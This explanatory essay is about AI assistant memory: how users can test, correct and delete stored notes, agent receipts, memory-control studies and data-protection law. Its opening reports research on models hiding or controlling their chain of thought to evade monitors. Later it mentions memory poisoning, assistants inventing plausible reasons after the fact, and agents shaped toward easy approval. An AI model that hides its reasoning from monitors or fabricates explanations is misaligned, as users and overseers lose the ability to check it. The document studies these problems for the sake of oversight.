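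A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to complete a task. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing on tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called reading such reasoning a promising way to spot bad intentions. They warned that this misses some misbehavior and could become less useful with future changes in how developers build models.

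Research in 2026 suggests this is starting to happen. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide things there. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that recent models were better at controlling their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

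AISI also found that models can solve harder problems without writing down any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models had managed would take about six minutes.

AISI told the models to leave certain things out of their reasoning and has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use, so these findings do not show that assistants hide their use of memories. Even when told to leave things out, recent models struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The finding that a model can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing anything down probably matters more to ordinary users. Such a model does not need to write "the user is allergic, so I'll leave out penicillin", and that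 step might be missing from its written reasoning just because it was easy.

The trend is likely to continue without a deliberate effort to change it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text, the skill their basic training teaches. It concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though it calls its measures imperfect. Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a possible remedy, an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. This helped with three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and made the reasoning of ordinary models more relevant to their answers. The tests were about helping monitors catch unsafe responses,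 so they don't show whether a user would get a truer answer to "Why did you do that?"

If the user asks later why the assistant acted, the model writes a new answer from whatever the software gives it at that moment, which may not include the memory it used the first time. It may then build a plausible reason out of the visible conversation. If the penicillin note is no longer included, the assistant might say that it avoided penicillin because resistance is common. The user would then argue about resistance and never look for the note.

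The assistant's account can still be a useful lead. When Willison asked about the sign in his picture, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned Half Moon Bay. That pointed him to the real cause, which he could confirm by reading his profile. A user can look up a specific memory if the assistant names one, but has nothing to look up if it only says "Based on what I know about you."

### What explanations do to the people who read them

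A faithful explanation also has to help the person reading it. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, a study of a music recommender, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished an explanation's soundness (how accurately it describes the system) from its completeness (how much of the system it describes). An explanation that mentions the penicillin note but leaves out the user's profile is sound but incomplete. One that attributes the action to something the user typed that morning instead is unsound.

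Completeness did more to help people understand how the recommender worked, and people who got fuller explanations were also more likely to think them worth the effort of reading. When explanations were very unsound, people found them harder to follow and stopped trusting them. The study had only 17 participants, divided between four versions, so it suggests these effects but doesn't measure them precisely. Still, it is evidence against the common assumption that ordinary people always want the shortest explanation.

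Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, seems to suggest the opposite. Students in an online course graded each other's essays, and software adjusted the grades to correct for bias. Some students saw only their final grade, some also got an explanation of the adjustment, and others got the explanation plus the original grades and how the software had changed them. Among students whose grade was lower than they expected, the explanation increased trust, but adding the grade details removed that gain. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in every version.

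Kulesza and colleagues were mainly interested in whether people understood the system, and Kizilcec in whether they trusted it. A student who sees that classmates gave very different marks to the same essay may have good reason to trust the result less. Similarly, a user who learns that the allergy note rests on a mother's guess should trust the assistant's advice less. A company that chose explanations to increase trust would be tempted to leave out such details.

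Facebook's ad explanations show how an explanation can contain true statements and still mislead. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, studied the text that appeared when someone clicked "Why am I seeing this?" They targeted volunteers with their own ads, so they knew which characteristics each ad had targeted. Apart from basics such as age and location, Facebook showed at most one characteristic, even if the advertiser had chosen several, and tended to show the most common one. An advertiser could therefore hide its use of a sensitive characteristic by adding one that nearly everybody shared.

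Facebook did say in its text that there might be other reasons for the ad. OpenAI likewise says that its source list may not show every factor. Such an admission is honest, but readers can't learn from it what is missing. It applies equally to an answer with one unlisted influence and an answer with twenty, so people will probably learn to ignore it. Naming what the list leaves out would be more useful, for example "This answer also used your profile, which this list can't show in detail". If the software can't determine whether the profile affected the answer, it can still report that the model received it.

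Source lists have an advantage over Facebook's explanations because no advertiser chooses what goes into an ordinary memory or gains from hiding it. The memories that companies try to plant through "Summarize with AI" buttons are an exception. If a list showed a harmless preference but omitted a planted instruction to recommend a company, the user would be in the same position as the people in Andreou's study. Researchers could check for this in much the same way, by planting memories with a known effect and counting how often they appear in the list.

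An explanation also has to answer the person's question. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) cites Miller, who reviewed some 250 social science articles and recommends that explanations be contrastive and selective. A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened instead of another. The user with the throat infection wants to know why the assistant didn't suggest penicillin. They can find out by comparing answers with and without the memory, but not from a list of everything that went into the answer.

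### A removal test that a user can run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Users therefore need to run a removal test more than once.

Suppose the user asks, "Which antibiotics do doctors usually prescribe for strep throat?" in ten new chats with personalisation on and ten with it off. They don't mention allergies. Before starting, they decide that an answer "avoids penicillin" if the first drug it recommends is not a penicillin. These are invented results:

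| Personalisation | Avoided penicillin | Recommended a penicillin first |
|---|---|---|
| On | 9 | 1 |
| Off | 2 | 8 |

Fisher's exact test calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap this large. If personalisation made no difference, chance alone sorted the 11 answers that avoided penicillin and the nine that didn't into the two groups. This is like writing the 20 answers on cards, shuffling them and dealing two piles of ten. There are 184,756 ways to choose the first pile, and in 1,012 of them the 11 cards that avoid penicillin split nine to two or more unevenly. Luck would therefore produce a gap this large about once in 180 tries, so personalisation very probably did affect the answers.

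The next table applies the same calculation to other results.

| Avoided penicillin with personalisation on | With it off | How often luck alone would give a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.5% |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 66% |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 21% |
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 10% |
| 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 100% |

Most people would try the last row, asking once each way and noticing that the answers differ. If answers vary by chance, that comparison shows nothing. Five chats of each kind are enough only if the results are completely clear-cut. A result like six against four in 20 chats doesn't rule out an effect of the memory, because a real but modest effect could easily produce it.

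Turning personalisation off removes the profile, the custom instructions and the past chats along with the penicillin note, so the nine-to-two result doesn't identify the note as the cause. To test the note separately, the user would need to save a copy of it, delete only that note, and run ten more chats with personalisation on. If two of those answers avoided penicillin, the note was probably responsible. If nine did, the assistant may have got the information about the allergy from somewhere else, such as the old chat about the sore throat. Even then, the note might be enough by itself to change the answer if that chat were gone.

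The test also can't show whether personalisation affected the answer the user got last Tuesday. With personalisation off, two answers in ten still avoided penicillin. So perhaps two of the nine that avoided it with personalisation on would have done so regardless, and the user can't tell which.

To make the result more reliable, the user should alternate between the two settings, in case the company updates the assistant halfway through. They should also delete each test chat, since the assistant might otherwise draw on it in the next one. Deletion and the off switch may not work completely, and if some personal information gets through, the difference will look smaller than it is. Anyone who tests many memories should also expect false alarms. If a user tests ten harmless memories and blames any whose result would occur by luck less than one time in 20, there is up to a 40% chance that they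 will blame at least one.

Running twenty chats to check one doubtful note is a lot of work, and few people will do it. A company could do it for them with a "Compare without this memory" button under an answer. Testing every memory this way would be expensive, since a hundred memories at ten extra answers each would take a thousand answers. Testing only the memory that the user suspects would take far fewer. The user would still have to know which memory to suspect, and a source list or the assistant's own account can help with that.

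### What agents record about their actions

A user shouldn't run this test on an agent by letting it send 20 emails. Once an assistant has acted, people mostly depend on the record it leaves.

Meta's agent, Muse, can carry on with a task after the user closes the app. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse's activity log records what the agent did and which permissions it had. The user can let it read email but not send it, and must approve each purchase, even at a shop they have already connected. They can also watch the agent use the browser, take over from it, or stop it. One payment option gives Muse a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, so the agent never sees the real card number.

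Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, work on their own cloud computers and use whichever apps the user connects. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, describes a "Recent Activity" view that showed what his dot had been doing. The dot asked for access to each new tool when a task needed it, and he found these requests natural and not annoying. But everything he said to it went into one long conversation where search didn't work, so he had to scroll back to find things from earlier the same day. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can write Custom Rules and that a separate check runs before a dot acts.

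ChatGPT Agent, an older OpenAI product, shows its reasoning and a trace of its actions as it works. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent needs the user for steps such as checking out a shopping basket, and that people can pause or stop it at any time. In some cases, the agent asks for feedback and goes ahead if it gets none. A record should therefore distinguish steps the user approved from steps the agent took without a reply.

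These controls are most useful when the user can recognise the mistake. GeekRadar points out that the total looks plausible when the price is correct but the shoe size is wrong. If the size came from an old memory, a record such as "Bought shoes, £60, approved by you" is accurate but doesn't help the user find the error. The same goes for "Sent form to dentist". The user needs to see the details that the agent supplied and where it got them.

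But more detail is not always better. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use two agents, Operator and Manus, for simple tasks. Most succeeded and were generally impressed, but they struggled with how much the agents communicated. The agents also acted as though people trusted them before they had done anything to earn it. A trace of every click would give people even more to read and do little to earn their trust.

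### A receipt for the dentist's form

A shop receipt is short, and it lists what a customer needs in order to dispute the bill. An agent could issue something similar after any action that affects other people or costs money. For the dentist's form, it might look like this:

| Line | Text on the receipt |
|---|---|
| What happened | Sent the new-patient form to your dentist on 3 March at 10:42 |
| Who asked | You, in a chat that morning: "Fill in the dentist's form for me" |
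| Who approved it | You pressed "Send" at 10:41. The approval screen did not show the allergy answer |
| Personal details sent | Name, date of birth, phone number, "Allergies: penicillin" |
| Check this | The allergy answer came from a saved memory. Last year you wrote, "my mother thinks I may be allergic to penicillin" |
| Without that memory | The allergy box stayed empty in a test copy of the form |
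| Not covered | Your profile was also available. Its effect was not tested |
| Can it be undone? | No. The dentist has the form |

The receipt shows all three kinds of evidence separately. The software should use its own log to fill in the time, the recipient, the approval and the details sent. A model could put these facts into plain sentences, but it shouldn't supply them, because it might invent a tidy story. The line about the test copy comes from a small removal test, in which the agent fills in the form again without the memory and doesn't send it. A form suits this test well because its boxes are easy to compare, whereas two pieces of medical advice can differ in dozens of ways. A few test copies would be more reliable than one.

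Most of the details on the form, such as the user's name, need no explanation, and giving a source for every box would make the important one hard to notice. The receipt therefore gives a source only for the allergy, because that answer is based on a second-hand remark. The software can do this only if it recorded that the answer was uncertain.

The approval screen should show the same "Check this" line before the assistant sends the form. The receipt is for people who missed that line, or who approved all actions of that kind months ago. Receipts should be easy to search by recipient, since the user may not discover the error until the dentist mentions it.

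Receipts record what an agent did, so they would not show a forgotten rule like Illingworth's, which only left things out. Suppose Muse looks for a birthday present and proposes a canvas bag, skipping every leather one because the user said two years ago that they were vegan. The receipt needs one more line, such as "Left out 14 leather bags because of a memory from 2024".

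## What can a person do on finding an error, and who can check for them?

A user who reads on the receipt that the dentist's form wrongly lists a penicillin allergy needs to phone the dentist. They also need to correct or delete the memory, or the next form may repeat the mistake. Before changing it, they should copy its wording and date, which they may need later to work out which other answers relied on it.

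### Correcting, suppressing, deleting and restoring

Correcting a memory replaces the wrong wording, which suits the penicillin note because the user still wants the assistant to know about a possible allergy. Suppressing a memory keeps it but makes the assistant bring it up less, which might suit someone who is tired of reminders of a divorce. Deleting is better for a detail that was never about the user, such as one from a pasted job advertisement. Restoring brings back an earlier version, so it helps only if that version was right.

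Choosing the wrong one can do harm. If the user deletes the penicillin note and the allergy is real, the assistant can no longer warn them. If they suppress it, the assistant might stop mentioning the allergy but still steer them away from penicillin, which would make the mistake harder to notice.

### Removing one fact from ChatGPT

Suppose a doctor's test rules out the allergy, and the user wants it removed from ChatGPT. By then ChatGPT may be able to find it in five places, and OpenAI's help page describes a separate step for each.

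| Where the allergy appears | What the user does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | Deletes the item | The chats, files and emails it came from |
| Saved memories | Deletes "User is allergic to penicillin" | Mentions of the allergy in past chats |
| Chats, including archived ones | Deletes the sore-throat chat and any later chat that mentions the allergy | A separate saved memory made from a chat |
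| Files in the ChatGPT library | Deletes the copy of the dentist's form | Chats that discussed the form |
| Connected apps, such as Gmail | Disconnects the app | Past chats that used its emails, and the emails themselves |

OpenAI warns that these changes can take time to take effect but doesn't recommend an order. It probably makes sense to remove the chats, files and app access first and the memories last, because the background process might otherwise rebuild a memory from a chat that is still there. The user could check the summary again a week or two later.

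The hardest step is finding every chat that mentions the fact. A search for "penicillin" would miss one that mentions only "my allergy". The source list can help, because it sometimes lets the user delete an old chat that contributed to an answer. Removing a fact may not be worth what the user loses with it. Deleting a chat also deletes everything else in it, and disconnecting Gmail because of one email ends ChatGPT's access to all the others. Some information may remain even after these steps, as it did in Jarin and colleagues' audit.

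In this case, correcting the memory may work better than deleting it. A memory that "a doctor tested the user in November and ruled out a penicillin allergy" gives the assistant information that contradicts an old email from the dentist. If the user deletes the incorrect memory but overlooks the email, the assistant has nothing that contradicts the email. The drawback of a correction is that ChatGPT still holds information about the user's health.

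ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button suppresses the information but leaves the chat, file or email it came from in place. The suppression is also hard to check, because memory can affect more than the words of an answer. For example, ChatGPT may use remembered details to write a web search, and OpenAI's help page doesn't explain whether the button affects searches.

Turning memory off also leaves past chats in the user's history, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory on again. The option "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the remembered information shown in the summary but keeps the chats. The summary omits some of what ChatGPT remembers, and a user can't tell from that description what happens to the omitted information.

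Some accounts have separate switches for saved memories and chat history. When a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what it learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but the saved memories remain. OpenAI may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off.

Many people would not find these controls. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, gave 15 regular AI users a test account and a conversation, and asked them to imagine that they didn't want the assistant to remember the conversation. Only three found the memory page by themselves. Seven asked the assistant to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number, then asked for the number as a test. The assistant replied that it didn't remember, but the number was still visible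 further up the chat, and the participant did not believe the reply.

### A rule that keeps information out

Xu and colleagues built FENCE so that people don't have to do this cleanup. The user sets a rule once about what the assistant may not remember, and FENCE applies it from then on.

To decide what the rule should cover, the researchers surveyed 146 people in the United States who had wanted an assistant to forget something. They described 179 incidents, which the researchers sorted into 15 categories of information. Some categories, such as health and finances, are familiar from privacy law, but others are less so, such as feelings of inadequacy, quarrels with friends or colleagues, and moments of loneliness or shame. The categories also depend on context. Someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology but not that they are looking for another job. Claude's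 setting for sensitive topics lists health, ethnicity, religion, politics and gender identity, so it covers only some of these categories.

FENCE protects all 15 categories by default, and users can turn off protection for any they want the assistant to remember. A language model checks their messages. When it detects a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours, or after up to a week if the user prefers. A banner shows the detected category, and the user can instead keep the chat but leave it out of memory, or treat it as an ordinary chat.

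The 15 participants did the same task with FENCE and with a version that only let them clean up afterwards. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people rated | Clean-up only | With FENCE | People who favoured FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 of 15 |
| Trust in how it manages memory (out of 5) | 3 | 4 | 10 of 15 |
| Understanding of what it remembers and why (out of 5) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 of 15 |
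| Mental effort (out of 9, lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 7 of 15 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in effort was not. Participants liked not having to clean up, but they had to think about which categories to choose and when to make an exception.

These ratings show how people felt about FENCE in a session of about an hour, using an invented situation and a system the researchers had designed themselves. Xu and colleagues conclude that participants did not lose useful features when protection was stronger. The rated tasks could hardly have revealed such a loss, because they didn't include a later conversation in which someone might miss a memory that FENCE had kept out.

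The ratings also don't measure how often FENCE protects the right conversations. In a separate test on 1,300 messages, its model detected 82% of the sensitive categories the researchers had identified, and 68% of its detections were correct. The best commercial model detected 94%, but a slightly smaller share of its detections were correct. About four in five test messages were sensitive. The proportion is far lower in ordinary chats, so a larger share of detections there would probably be false alarms.

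A correct detection can also have an unwanted result. One participant pointed out that a novelist might want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. Another objection was that a single sensitive remark could keep an entire chat out of memory, including months of useful material.

FENCE would have prevented the false penicillin note, because the chat about the sore throat concerns health. But it would also have deleted the mother's original remark after a day, and a user with a real allergy would have to remember to make an exception. FENCE also doesn't help the user judge whether a stored memory is true.

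### Showing people what a model could infer

MemoAnalyzer, an earlier browser add-on built by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (*Ghost of the past*, 2024), would have been more useful for spotting the mistake. It lists private details a model could infer from the current chat and saved memories. More sensitive details appear redder, and those inferred with more confidence appear more solid. Clicking on a detail highlights the words it was inferred from, which the user can edit. For the penicillin note, a user could have seen "my mother thinks" highlighted beside the supposed allergy.

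The researchers first interviewed 40 people on a university campus, of whom 35 had never opened the page for managing memories. Of the other five, three deleted everything, two kept everything, and none corrected individual mistakes.

In the main test, 36 people did everyday tasks over five days with MemoAnalyzer, with an imitation of ChatGPT's memory, and with a version that had no automatic memory. In a later analysis of 25 of these people, GPT-4o could infer about 22% fewer private details from what they had left in MemoAnalyzer than from what they had left in the imitation of ChatGPT. People spent about 30 seconds per session managing private details with MemoAnalyzer and 24 seconds with the imitation, but total task time did not differ significantly.

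This is evidence that people will remove private details if a system points them out, at least for five days. The participants were mostly young, and the researchers had told them to disguise personal information, so they might behave differently with their real details. They clicked on the listed details less often towards the end. The researchers take this to mean that people had dealt with their main concerns, but getting used to the list would produce the same pattern.

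MemoAnalyzer shows its list during every conversation, so people are more likely to tire of it than of FENCE's one-time choice. It also writes the user's edits into the old chat, which destroys the original words needed to show where a memory came from. A product could use a standing rule to keep some topics out of memory and show the source of whatever it does remember, though neither study tested the two together.

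### What the law adds

If a product's own controls fail, a user may have legal rights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them and to know who has received it. They can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. Completing the data would suit the penicillin note, which leaves out the mother's doubt. People can also have data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it. A company normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex.

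These rights can also apply to inferred memories, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person. An inference may be harder to correct than a fact. If an assistant has stored that a user seems anxious about their health, the company could argue that the entry accurately records what its system concluded. The user might do better to add a statement disagreeing with the entry or ask the company to delete it.

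An access request could also reveal what a memory page leaves out. The user should ask specifically for saved memories, summaries and inferences, including any the page does not display, with their dates and sources. A general request might produce only the standard download, which, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, no longer includes ChatGPT's memory entries.

California's privacy law gives residents similar rights against larger businesses, which must respond within 45 days, or 90 with an extension. The law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see inferences a business made itself. The right to deletion is narrower because it covers only information the business collected from the person. A company might therefore have to show a user its guess about their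 health but could argue that it doesn't have to delete that guess.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the check had worked. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people in this position are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

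The Court added that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This resembles a removal test, but the ruling concerns automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It probably doesn't apply to advice about antibiotics that the user is free to ignore, but it might apply if an insurer's automated system refused cover because of a recorded allergy.

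In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages of guidance on applying these rules to agents. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the rights of access, correction and erasure can apply to an agent's memories and logs. Under the guidance, organisations should set rules for what an agent may store and for how long, and keeping data "just in case" can conflict with the law. An organisation remains responsible for what its agent does with personal data, however independently the agent acts.

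AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is guidance for organisations that use agents, and it expressly excludes agents that people use at home. The UK's regulator, the ICO, warned in a January 2026 report that the complexity of agents may make it harder for people to exercise their rights. That report is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes. For now, someone who finds a wrong note in an assistant they use at home has general rights but little official advice on how those rights apply.

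### Whose job is the checking?

Almost everything described so far gives the user more work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object that responsibility for overseeing AI agents already falls "almost entirely on users". They argue that companies tell people to check for mistakes but rarely give them what they need to do so.

It also argues that overseeing an agent makes people worse at overseeing it. As the agent does more, they get less practice at the task and know less about what is going on. They approve things more quickly and are least prepared when something unusual happens. Some of the evidence is preliminary, including programmers' own accounts of losing concentration, and none of it concerns memory pages. But Anthropic's testers had similar trouble, missing most of the dangerous commands put in front of them.

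Poor checking could also mislead the company. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers who treat approval as a sign of success may train agents to produce whatever tired people approve most easily. A company could make a similar mistake with memory by assuming that any note the user hasn't corrected is accurate, when the user may never have seen it.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design with human attention in mind, for example by having people record their own view before they see the agent's. They also want organisations that use agents to provide training, breaks and a second reviewer for important actions. People using an assistant at home have no employer to arrange this, so the developer would have to do more. The AEPD likewise lists shifting all responsibility to the user as one of the threats that agents pose.

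Companies can't do all of the checking, however, because often only the user knows whether a memory is true. An engineer can't tell from a chat log whether the user went to Singapore, or whether they were asking about Nirvana for a friend. To verify every note, a company would have to investigate its users, which would be worse than the occasional mistake.

But much of the work requires no private knowledge. A company can test whether its software drops words such as "my mother thinks", whether its memory page is complete and whether deletion works. It also knows far better than the user where it keeps copies of a fact, so it is hard to justify asking people to look in five places for a record of a penicillin allergy. ChatGPT could find the likely copies, show them together and let the user confirm which ones to remove. The user would still have to answer questions about their own life, which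 the assistant should ask when the answers matter.

### Who can check on a user's behalf?

Researchers can look for faults in donated data, as Dash and colleagues did when they measured how many of ChatGPT's memories lacked support. This can reveal a problem that affects thousands of people, but it doesn't correct any donor's notes unless the researchers report back. Donating data also exposes private material to strangers, some of it about friends and relatives who never agreed to this. Removing their names may not hide who they are.

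Test accounts avoid most of this because the people in them are invented. *MemAudit* created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, and had an agent help them with tasks in which those characteristics might come up. It then tried to reconstruct the characteristics from what the agent had stored. Agents completed nearly all the tasks, even without any memory, but reconstruction scored only about 0.6 out of 1. An assistant that seems to work well may therefore have a poor record of its user. Such tests can find general faults with little risk to anyone's privacy.

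Regulators can go further and order a company to fix a fault for everyone. It makes sense to complain to them if a company refuses a request or its deletion controls don't work. However, a complaint is unlikely to help before next week's dental appointment, and the user may have to show officials the note and the conversation behind it.

Family members sometimes know the facts, as in the penicillin example, where the mother is the best person to explain why she suspected an allergy. The user can ask her what happened without showing her the whole memory page, which might also include the user's debts, relationships or complaints about her. Someone who helps an elderly parent manage an account may have to see everything, so it would be useful if products let people share a single memory for checking.

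A second AI could read hundreds of memories and compare each one with the chat it came from. Mitchell and colleagues suggest "guardian agents" that alert people when their oversight is weakening, and the ICO mentions agents that could help people manage their privacy. An AI checker could notice that "may be allergic" had become "is allergic". It could also miss a lot, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when Kwon asked it to find misleading memories, and it couldn't know whether the mother was right.

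The checker would need access to the user's memories and chats, and perhaps their email. If another company ran it, that company would receive much of the same private information. The ICO lists the concentration of personal information in assistants as a risk. A small model on the user's computer would reduce this problem. FENCE's detector ran locally in the study, although an outside service wrote the replies. The checker should flag doubtful memories and leave the changes to the user, since otherwise its mistakes would alter memories without the user knowing.

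### Shared and teenage accounts

All of this assumes that one person uses the account. If a couple shares one, "User is allergic to penicillin" could be true of one partner and false of the other. Correcting it for one could make it wrong for the other, so the note needs to say which partner it describes. Checking also becomes less private, because a source list or version history could show one partner what the other had asked. Xu and colleagues designed FENCE's disappearing chats partly for people who worry that someone else will open their account. Separate accounts are better where people can have them. Sharing an account also complicates a legal request for a copy of the data, because the GDPR doesn't allow one person's copy to harm the rights of others.

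Teenagers may need help checking what an assistant remembers, but they also have good reasons to want privacy. OpenAI lets a parent or guardian manage some memory controls on a teenager's linked account. A parent may well know more than a 14-year-old about a childhood reaction to penicillin. But the assistant's memory might also include the teenager's questions about sexuality, or about trouble at home that involves the parent. Letting parents turn memory off reveals much less than letting them read it. An assistant could let a teenager send a parent one question, such as whether the allergy was ever confirmed, without showing the parent anything else.
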